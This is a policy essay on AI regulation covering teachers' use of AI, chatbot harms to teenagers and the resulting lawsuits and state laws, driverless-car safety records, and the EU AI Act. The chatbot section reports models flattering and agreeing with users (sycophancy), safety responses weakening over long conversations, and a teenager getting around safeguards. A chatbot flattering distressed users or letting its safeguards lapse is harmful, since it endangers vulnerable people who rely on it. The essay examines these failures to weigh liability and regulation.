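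Teachers may also rely too much on AI in their own work. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave some teachers in a Turkish school chain an AI assistant for preparing lessons and exercises. The trial lasted ten weeks and involved 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. Motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations among students whose teachers had the assistant. Their average test scores did not change, but scores fell among those whose teachers had weaker records before the trial. If that result holds up, teachers would be least effective as a safeguard for the students who most need good teaching.

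A design rule would depend less on each teacher's skill. It could require homework and practice tools to ask for a student's attempt before giving a full solution. An inspector could check this in an afternoon by asking the tool for answers. England's education department issued product standards in January 2026 asking suppliers to protect students' own thinking, for example by offering hints first, but the standards are guidance and carry no fine.

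Such a rule could also be too rigid. A full worked solution sometimes helps a beginner, and the undergraduates who used ordinary AI as a tutor learned from it. Instead of dictating the design, regulators could require evidence that students who use the product do at least as well on an exam without AI as students who never had it. Neither rule would stop a student from asking a free chatbot on a phone for the answer.

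## Chatbots and young users

Free chatbots reached students' phones without any required safety test. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Character.AI, a start-up whose users create and talk to fictional characters, opened its service around the same time. Neither company had to show an outside authority how its product would respond to a distressed teenager. Both set a minimum age of 13 in the United States, but for years they mostly took users' word for their age. By 2025, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, according to a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group.

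Companion chatbots are built for friendship, romance or role play, while general chatbots such as ChatGPT are built mainly for questions and tasks. Teenagers turn to both for emotional support. Several teenagers have died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot, and their parents have sued. These lawsuits are a good test of the claim that existing law, applied after harm, is enough.

### How a conversation can go wrong

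Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The resulting tendency to flatter and agree is called sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it had made the model too flattering. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who got agreeable replies about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they trusted those replies more. Agreement is usually harmless, but it can be dangerous for someone who feels hopeless or has lost touch with reality.

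Other features can deepen an attachment. In a petition included in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers for several plaintiffs listed a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike expressions of empathy, and constant availability. Garcia (2025), whose son's death led to the first of these lawsuits, told the Senate that chatbot memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids."

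Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT might refer someone to a crisis line at the first mention of suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that its safety training should have prevented. This probably happens because a model bases each reply on the whole conversation, so a long exchange can outweigh what it learned from shorter examples. OpenAI added that its blocking software sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot for hours is therefore more exposed to weakened safeguards than someone who asks a quick question.

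### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired the founders. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices.

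On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Courts don't usually apply product liability to words and ideas, but she ruled that an app can be a product where the alleged defect lies in its design. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* lists the alleged defects, which included characters with human mannerisms, no age checks, and no way to report problems or exclude indecent content. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. She dismissed the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

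The companies had also argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive a chatbot's output. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech at that stage. The free-speech group FIRE called her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman (2025) argued that strings of words are speech by definition and that nobody can separate an app's design from its content. His second objection is hard to dismiss because a character's human mannerisms consist largely of what it writes, though a missing age check is easier to treat as a design fault.

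The parties settled the case on confidential terms around the start of 2026, before a higher court could resolve these questions or a jury could decide whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death. Conway's order therefore remains an early ruling that other judges may follow or ignore.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, alleging defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued.

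OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 response, the company argued that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms by getting around its safeguards. ChatGPT could have made those referrals and still failed in the way OpenAI had described in August, with good early replies giving way to worse ones.

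In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raines' case with 11 others and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping, while Adam's father opposed it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) noted that two of the eight cases in the original request involved minors, Adam and a 17-year-old, so this litigation is mostly about adults. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No trial appears to have begun by early December 2026.

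More families have sued in the meantime. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced a case over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib.

### What the companies changed

| Date | Company | Change | Recent event |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | A pop-up directing users who mention self-harm to a crisis line | Garcia's lawsuit |
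| December 2024 | Character.AI | A separate, more restricted model for users under 18 | A lawsuit by two Texas families |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls | The Raines' lawsuit |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | A default model retrained to respond better to distress | The same lawsuit and a federal inquiry |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | An end to open-ended chat for users under 18 | California's companion-chatbot law |
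| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates whether a user is under 18 | The California law taking effect |

Supporters of liability can point out that both companies made substantial changes before any verdict. The timing suggests that the lawsuits influenced these changes, but news coverage, Senate hearings and new legislation came in the same months, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

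The October 2025 retraining was quick. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The new version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of response in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the version released in mid-August. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the 9% failure rate does not describe ordinary use. Clinicians who compared 630 responses found that the new version gave 52% fewer undesired ones than GPT-4o. Almost three years after releasing ChatGPT, the company also said it would add emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests for future models.

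### What the numbers can and cannot show

OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts this at about 1.2 million people a week, out of roughly 800 million users of all ages.

That figure does not show that chatbots cause suicidal thoughts. People who already have such thoughts may turn to a chatbot because it is private, free and available at night. In a 2023 government survey, about one in five American high-school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, and most of that year passed before chatbots were common among teenagers. To find an effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use chatbots, and OpenAI's estimate has no comparison group. The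 estimate also depends on software that wrongly flags some harmless conversations as dangerous. The scale still matters, because if chatbots harmed or helped just one in a thousand of those users, they would affect 1,200 people a week.

The evidence that chatbots harm users is suggestive at best. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but the researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have used it more. A RAND team asked three leading chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude handled the safest and most dangerous questions much as clinicians advised, but all three chatbots were inconsistent on the questions in between. This inconsistency is evidence that the products are unreliable,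 but it doesn't show that they have injured anyone.

The best evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built for therapy. Among 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, those who used it for four weeks improved much more than those on a waiting list. Average depression symptoms fell by 51% among users with depression. But clinicians helped design Therabot and staff watched its messages for signs of danger, so the trial is weak evidence about how a general chatbot affects a teenager who uses it alone.

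In another RAND survey, 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93% of those found it helpful. Their ratings are some evidence that the advice helped, but students in the Turkish math trial misjudged how much a chatbot had helped them. There seems to be no trial of general or companion chatbots among suicidal teenagers, and an ethical one would be hard to design.

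### Federal inquiries and state suits

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and Snap, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The companies had to answer, but the commission issued the orders under its power to study an industry, and they set no standard for the products. The commission does not appear to have published its findings. In October 2026, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over consumer harms. The subpoenas are part of a wider investigation of AI companies, which the commission has confirmed, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026).

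Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and attorneys general from eight more states followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, including to parents. The states also accuse it of using sycophancy to build dependence and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

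These deception suits avoid some of the difficulty of proving what caused a particular death, because a false claim can be illegal whether or not anyone died. But a law against deception applies to what a company says about its product, so a developer that promised nothing about safety would be harder to hold liable.

### Where liability works and where it fails

Liability law adapted quickly to chatbots, which legislators had not foreseen. Conway applied existing rules on defective products to a chatbot without waiting for a new statute. Courts increasingly ask whether a software feature resembles something product law already covers, such as a warning or a safeguard, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). Under that approach, a defendant that eventually wins may still have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments.

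Liability's main weakness here is delay. Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for minors 21 months after Sewell's death. A regulator might not have known in 2022 to test for emotional dependence, but the danger was partly foreseen. Garcia alleged that Google had declined to release the chatbot in 2021, after employees warned that people might read too much meaning into its output. Goldman pointed out that Google may have answered those concerns later.

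Causation will be hard to prove at trial. Suicide usually has several causes, and a jury would have to decide whether a safer design would have changed what the person did. The answer may differ from one child to another, even if both used the same product.

Families may have excellent reasons to accept private settlements, but these settlements also keep other people from learning what went wrong. Garcia's case ended before the companies' records could be examined at a public trial. Litigation over social media shows the same tendency. *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* (Patton, 2026) reports a confidential settlement a month before a trial meant to guide many similar cases.

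A defendant may run out of money. Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced in October 2026 that it had entered bankruptcy and wanted to sell itself. The company cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Bankruptcy generally freezes lawsuits against a company, and anyone with an unpaid claim has to share what remains with other creditors. Supporters of liability could still call the bankruptcy proof that careless companies pay. Forty attorneys general joined a request for protections for children and consumers in any sale of the business or its assets (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026).

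### The new state laws

States began to write rules for companion chatbots while the first lawsuits were under way:

- New York's first law, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts with a referral to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.
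- California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a published protocol on suicide and self-harm. Users known to be minors must get a reminder every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.
- California added laws in September 2026 that limit chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, and penalize technology companies for harm to children, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026).
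- New York's second law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors, including chatbots that pretend to be human or encourage self-harm, as LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reported.

State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). President Trump's December 2025 request for a preemption bill exempted child-safety laws.

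These laws are binding standards. SB 243 also makes it easier to hold a company liable, since a plaintiff can point to a missing protocol instead of proving that the whole design was defective. But it does not require companies to test chatbots before release.

### Privacy and over-blocking

A rule that applies only to minors gives companies a reason to verify age, which can mean checking adults too. People may have to hand over an identity document or a face scan before they can ask about something private, and that data can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age. To limit this risk, New York's new law requires companies to offer a way to verify age without government identification and to delete the age data afterwards.

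Goldman argued in May 2025 that the First Amendment forbids mandatory age checks online. A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites. That ruling weakens his argument but does not settle whether a state can require age checks for a chatbot that mostly discusses homework and friendships.

Strict rules can also cut people off from chatbots that help them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in October 2025 because he feared it might effectively ban minors from using chatbots. A teenager with abusive parents may have nobody else to talk to when they turn to a chatbot, and a refusal could feel like another rejection. OpenAI trained its models to stay in a conversation about self-harm and offer support. The Raines argue in court that OpenAI weakened a safeguard by replacing its earlier policy of refusal.

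Because dangerous conversations are rare, detection software can wrongly flag many users who are not at risk. Suppose that 1.2 million of 800 million users are at risk, and that the software finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 800,000 by mistake. Those mistakes do little damage if a flag only brings up a crisis-line number, but much more if it ends the conversation or alerts the police.

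These objections are strong against age checks and automatic blocking, but they hardly apply to a required test before release. Testers could run simulated conversations, including very long ones, without collecting anyone's identity or shutting anyone out. OpenAI already does this voluntarily. Choosing the pass mark would be harder, because the clinicians who rated its models' responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A regulator could start with failures that nearly all clinicians agree on, such as encouraging self-harm. It would also have to keep writing new conversations so that companies could not just train their models on the old ones.

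## Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the strongest case for the permissive approach. Measuring how often they kill people requires driving them an enormous distance on public roads, and every year of waiting leaves the driving to humans, who cause most of the tens of thousands of road deaths in the United States each year. Waymo, a sister company of Google and the largest American robotaxi operator, now has a much better safety record than human drivers on the city streets it serves. It achieved this without federal approval of its software, though other binding rules applied throughout.

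### Who has to approve a driverless car

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets for equipment such as brakes and airbags. NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale, and none of its standards covers how well software drives.

The agency's main powers apply afterwards. It can investigate a defect and order a recall, which for driving software usually means an update that the company sends to every car. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, whereas requirements for AI laboratories to report incidents have only recently begun. At first, car companies had to report even minor contact. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car that scrapes its underside while turning into a parking lot.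 In 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold, bringing it closer to what human drivers must report to the police.

Some states also require a permit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Another state agency licenses paid rides. Arizona has mostly asked companies for a written statement that their cars can obey traffic law.

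In 2026, federal regulators worked to remove equipment rules written for human drivers. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), published in March, proposes to drop the gear display requirement for cars without manual controls. In June, NHTSA began a similar process for the brake pedal but kept its limits on stopping distance. Neither change can take effect until the agency issues a final rule. At the end of July, regulators cleared some robotaxis to operate without steering wheels, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026).

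Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was also working on rules for how the cars behave on the road. The law firm Sidley described a longer-term plan for NHTSA to choose performance measures for driving software. The Department of Transportation also urged developers to stop their cars from obstructing police, fire trucks and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. The administration has ruled out licensing for AI models, but if NHTSA finishes the performance rule, it will be the first federal standard for the driving itself.

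### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a driverless car would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. They used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven.

To claim with 95% confidence that a driverless car causes deaths no more often than human drivers, a tester needs it to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do that. The distance follows from the human rate, *r*, of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car with that rate has a chance of about e^(−*rn*) of covering *n* miles without a death, and 95% confidence requires that chance to be no more than 1 in 20. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 1/20 gives the minimum distance, *n* = ln 20 ÷ *r*.

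That distance assumes no deaths. By the same reasoning, one death along the way raises it to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the formula requires fewer than four million injury-free miles. A company can drive that far with trained safety drivers ready to take over. The mileage argument therefore justifies deploying cars to learn their death rate, but it doesn't excuse a company from measuring injuries first. Kalra and Paddock also wanted developers to invent other kinds of test. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who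 had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Waymo ran this test itself, and the result depends on how realistic the simulation was.

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. This does not settle the question, because there were deaths in crashes involving the cars. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. At the human rate, only about three deaths would be expected over that distance, so a slightly higher or lower count for Waymo would not mean much. Waymo accepts that its cars have not yet driven far enough to support a conclusion about deaths.

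### The cost of waiting

If proof takes that long, a regulator has to decide without it. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimates how many lives a cautious decision could cost. They modeled 500 possible futures, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them in detail:

| | Early release | Late release |
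|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Cars released early save more lives because they start replacing human drivers 20 years sooner and improve as they drive, becoming about 90% safer than people by 2035. Early release saves more lives in all 500 scenarios over the long term and in most of them over the short term.

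The result depends on several assumptions in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), including how quickly the cars spread, whether they lead people to travel more, how fast they improve, and whether owners can upgrade older ones. It also depends heavily on how much developers learn from the cars' use. If developers could learn as much from simulation and safety drivers, fewer people would die because of the wait.

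The assumption that matters most for policy is that the cars are already better than people when they go on sale. The model compares slightly safer cars with nearly perfect ones, so it gives no support for releasing a car whose safety nobody knows. Kalra acknowledged that a regulator would need some way of telling when a car had passed the threshold, and that no accepted method existed. She also warned that a backlash after one crash "could grind the industry to a halt," and thought the right moment for release was probably somewhere between the two extremes. (Her husband was then president of a driverless-vehicle company, which RAND disclosed and said had no influence on the work.)

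Uncertainty about whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers is easier to accept when the fleet is small. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. If driverless cars covered 1% of that, human drivers would have caused about 330 deaths over the same distance. Cars 10% worse than people would add about 33 deaths a year, and cars 10% better would prevent as many. With a fleet one hundredth that size, the difference is less than one death a year either way, but the cars still drive 300 million miles, enough to learn a lot about injuries. Nearly all the benefit in RAND's model comes later, when the cars are common and much safer, so starting small loses little of it.

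### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes its crash figures and compares them with those of human drivers in the same cities. These are the numbers of crashes with any reported injury, per million miles, through June 2026:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
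| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% rarer than for human drivers. The figures include crashes that other people caused.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the counties it serves. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Each step is defensible, but together they change the result a lot. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

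The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports on 977 incidents involving several companies' automated cars from 2021 to 2024. They judged that only 22% of the real crashes on public roads were ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (with a plausible range of 60% to 75%), and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than human drivers'.

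In San Francisco, the estimate of Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. Teoh and his colleagues counted police-reported crashes across the whole urban area and found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, less than a fifth of the figure Waymo uses. Waymo's own rate in their data was 0.31, still 76% lower than the human rate. There is little doubt that Waymo has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but how many fewer is uncertain.

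Robotaxis have this advantage partly because they often drive empty. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody in it, which leaves fewer people to injure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also pointed out this limitation. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo has 82% fewer crashes that set one off in any vehicle. In an outside review of Waymo's 45 most serious crashes over a period in 2025, Understanding AI judged that the crash most clearly Waymo's fault was one in which a wheel came off.

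This evidence doesn't test RAND's case for releasing cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers. Earlier studies, using different methods, put the same program's crash rate 64% below that of human drivers in 2017, during testing, and 55% below it in 2024. The company seems to have waited to release its cars until they were much safer than human drivers. It is also unclear how much the cars have improved through use. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the 2023 figure is based on 16 crashes, and the mix of cities changed.

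### The freeway ban

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In a second incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing in the construction zone.

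The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had kept entering work zones despite earlier corrections. The order restricted Waymo's commercial and driverless testing permits but left its city service running (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It was the second such halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

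The 82% figure covers only surface streets, so the ban doesn't contradict it, but the ban does show why a car with a good record on one kind of road should not automatically be allowed on another. Cars in a fleet also run much the same software, so a fault that one human driver might have can appear in thousands of cars at once. Three of the cars drove into the same closure. A fleet with a fault like that can still have a low crash rate for a long time if nobody is standing in the work zone when a car drives in.

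Shared software also makes faults quicker to repair, in principle. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars after some had illegally passed stopped school buses. But Austin's school district had reported new violations even after Waymo said it had updated the cars. By the end of November 2026 Waymo had announced two more recalls, one for a problem it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Until there is a fix, a recall protects the public only if the company restricts the cars' use, either voluntarily or because a regulator requires it.

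### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The agency said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide within days, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024.

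The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA, and admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. Learning from deployment depends on honest reports, and companies have an obvious reason to file misleading ones after a bad crash. In this case, regulators learned the truth within weeks and had the power to act on it.

Tesla's record is much harder to judge. It began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and later removed the employee from some cars. Companies do not have to report how far their cars drive, and only Waymo does, according to IIHS. Nobody outside Tesla can therefore calculate a comparable crash rate for its cars. Tesla has also often asked NHTSA to keep its descriptions of crashes confidential.

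Most of what is known about Tesla concerns another product, the driver-assistance software in cars that people own, which needs an attentive human. In December 2023 the company recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system made it too easy for drivers to stop paying attention. In April 2024 NHTSA linked misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes and opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Automation bias is a particular problem for this kind of product, because the software drives well enough that people trust it more than they should. Waymo's results are not evidence about the safety of this kind of product.

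### Whether this is still permissive

At the federal level, driverless cars are mostly deployed without binding safety standards. Waymo needed no approval for its software, and its driverless miles in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Phoenix is strong evidence in favor of deploying without such standards, because Waymo has driven more miles there than anywhere else and had 71% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even though the state required very little in advance.

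Arizona's light rules worked less well with Uber, which was less careful. In December 2016 Uber refused to get a California permit for its test cars, so California revoked their registrations and Uber moved them to Arizona. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests. A California permit might not have prevented her death, since California also allowed testing with safety drivers, but Arizona had left it almost entirely to Uber to decide whether its cars were ready.

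California requires a company to get permission at each stage, so it does not fit the definition of the permissive approach. The DMV also issued its freeway order before anyone was injured, so the order was not a correction after harm. Yet the state has been fairly open to the technology. It gave Waymo permits years before anyone could know the cars' death rate, and more than half of the company's driverless miles are in California. A company can start without proof of safety if it starts small, reports its crashes and accepts that the state can take its cars off the road within days.

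That arrangement relies on conditions that are unusual in AI. Police have recorded human crashes for decades, which provides a baseline for judging driverless cars. Crashes are also hard to miss, unlike a wrongly rejected benefit claim or a bad summary of intelligence, and reporting them is compulsory. Finally, the DMV could bar Waymo from freeways but still allow it on city streets, a much easier decision than shutting down the whole company.

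The main gap in the public data is mileage. Crash counts mean little without the distance driven, and the public knows that distance for Waymo only because the company chooses to publish it. Teoh and colleagues recommended that every operator report its miles by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. The companies already have these numbers, so a reporting requirement would cost them almost nothing, and it would not keep any cars off the road.

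## Binding AI laws in the European Union and Colorado

California's permits cover only driverless cars, but in 2024 the European Union and Colorado each passed a binding law covering many uses of AI, from hiring to public benefits. Companies and governments worried about competition soon pressed for changes. The EU postponed its main requirements until December 2027, and Colorado replaced its law with a narrower one before the original took effect. Neither law's central duties have bound anyone yet, so the two cases are better evidence about the politics of binding rules than about their effects.

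### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act, applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters, and to organizations that use the systems there. Its requirements depend mainly on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk:

| Level | Examples | Rule |
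|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools | Ban |
| High | Software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates credit; AI in robot-assisted surgery | Checks before sale, monitoring afterwards |
| Limited | Chatbots, AI-generated images | Disclosure that it is AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters, most video games | No specific duty |

Most of the act concerns high-risk systems. Before selling one, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must:

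1. Identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures chosen in advance.
2. Check that the data is relevant and representative, and look for bias in it.
3. Design the system so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee and stop it.
4. Write technical documentation, and instructions that state how accurate the system is.
5. Set up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and fixing faults.
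6. Complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets the requirements, and in most cases register the system in an EU database.

After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

Most of these systems do not need a regulator's approval. The provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the process is much lighter than the approval of a new drug. The rules are stricter for biometric systems such as face recognition. Under Article 43 of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), the provider can assess such a system itself only if it has applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise, an outside body must assess the system.

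A provider can also decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. American agencies can similarly relabel their systems, but a European provider has to document its reasoning and can face a fine if it is wrong.

Article 99, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, sets maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for breaking most other rules. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €60,000 for selling an untested hiring tool, although the authorities could also order the tool off the market. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to the national regulator.

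Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, such as documenting how they trained their models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

The act exempts AI used exclusively for "military, defence or national security purposes," no matter who uses it, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A European army could use targeting software like Maven without meeting any of these requirements. The act would also do little about some civilian problems that American agencies and courts have faced. A companion chatbot usually counts as limited risk, so its maker must disclose that the chatbot is a machine but need not test how it responds to a suicidal teenager. Australia's Robodebt formula would probably fall outside the act, which covers only systems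 that infer how to produce their output.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the act. The European Parliament approved a revised version on June 16, 2026, in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the member states' governments followed on June 29. The changes took effect on July 27.

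| Rules | Original date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | February 2, 2025 | In force |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Disclosure and labeling | August 2, 2026 | In force, after an extra four months for existing systems to mark AI-generated content |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | In force since December 2, 2026 |
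| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits | August 2, 2026 | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
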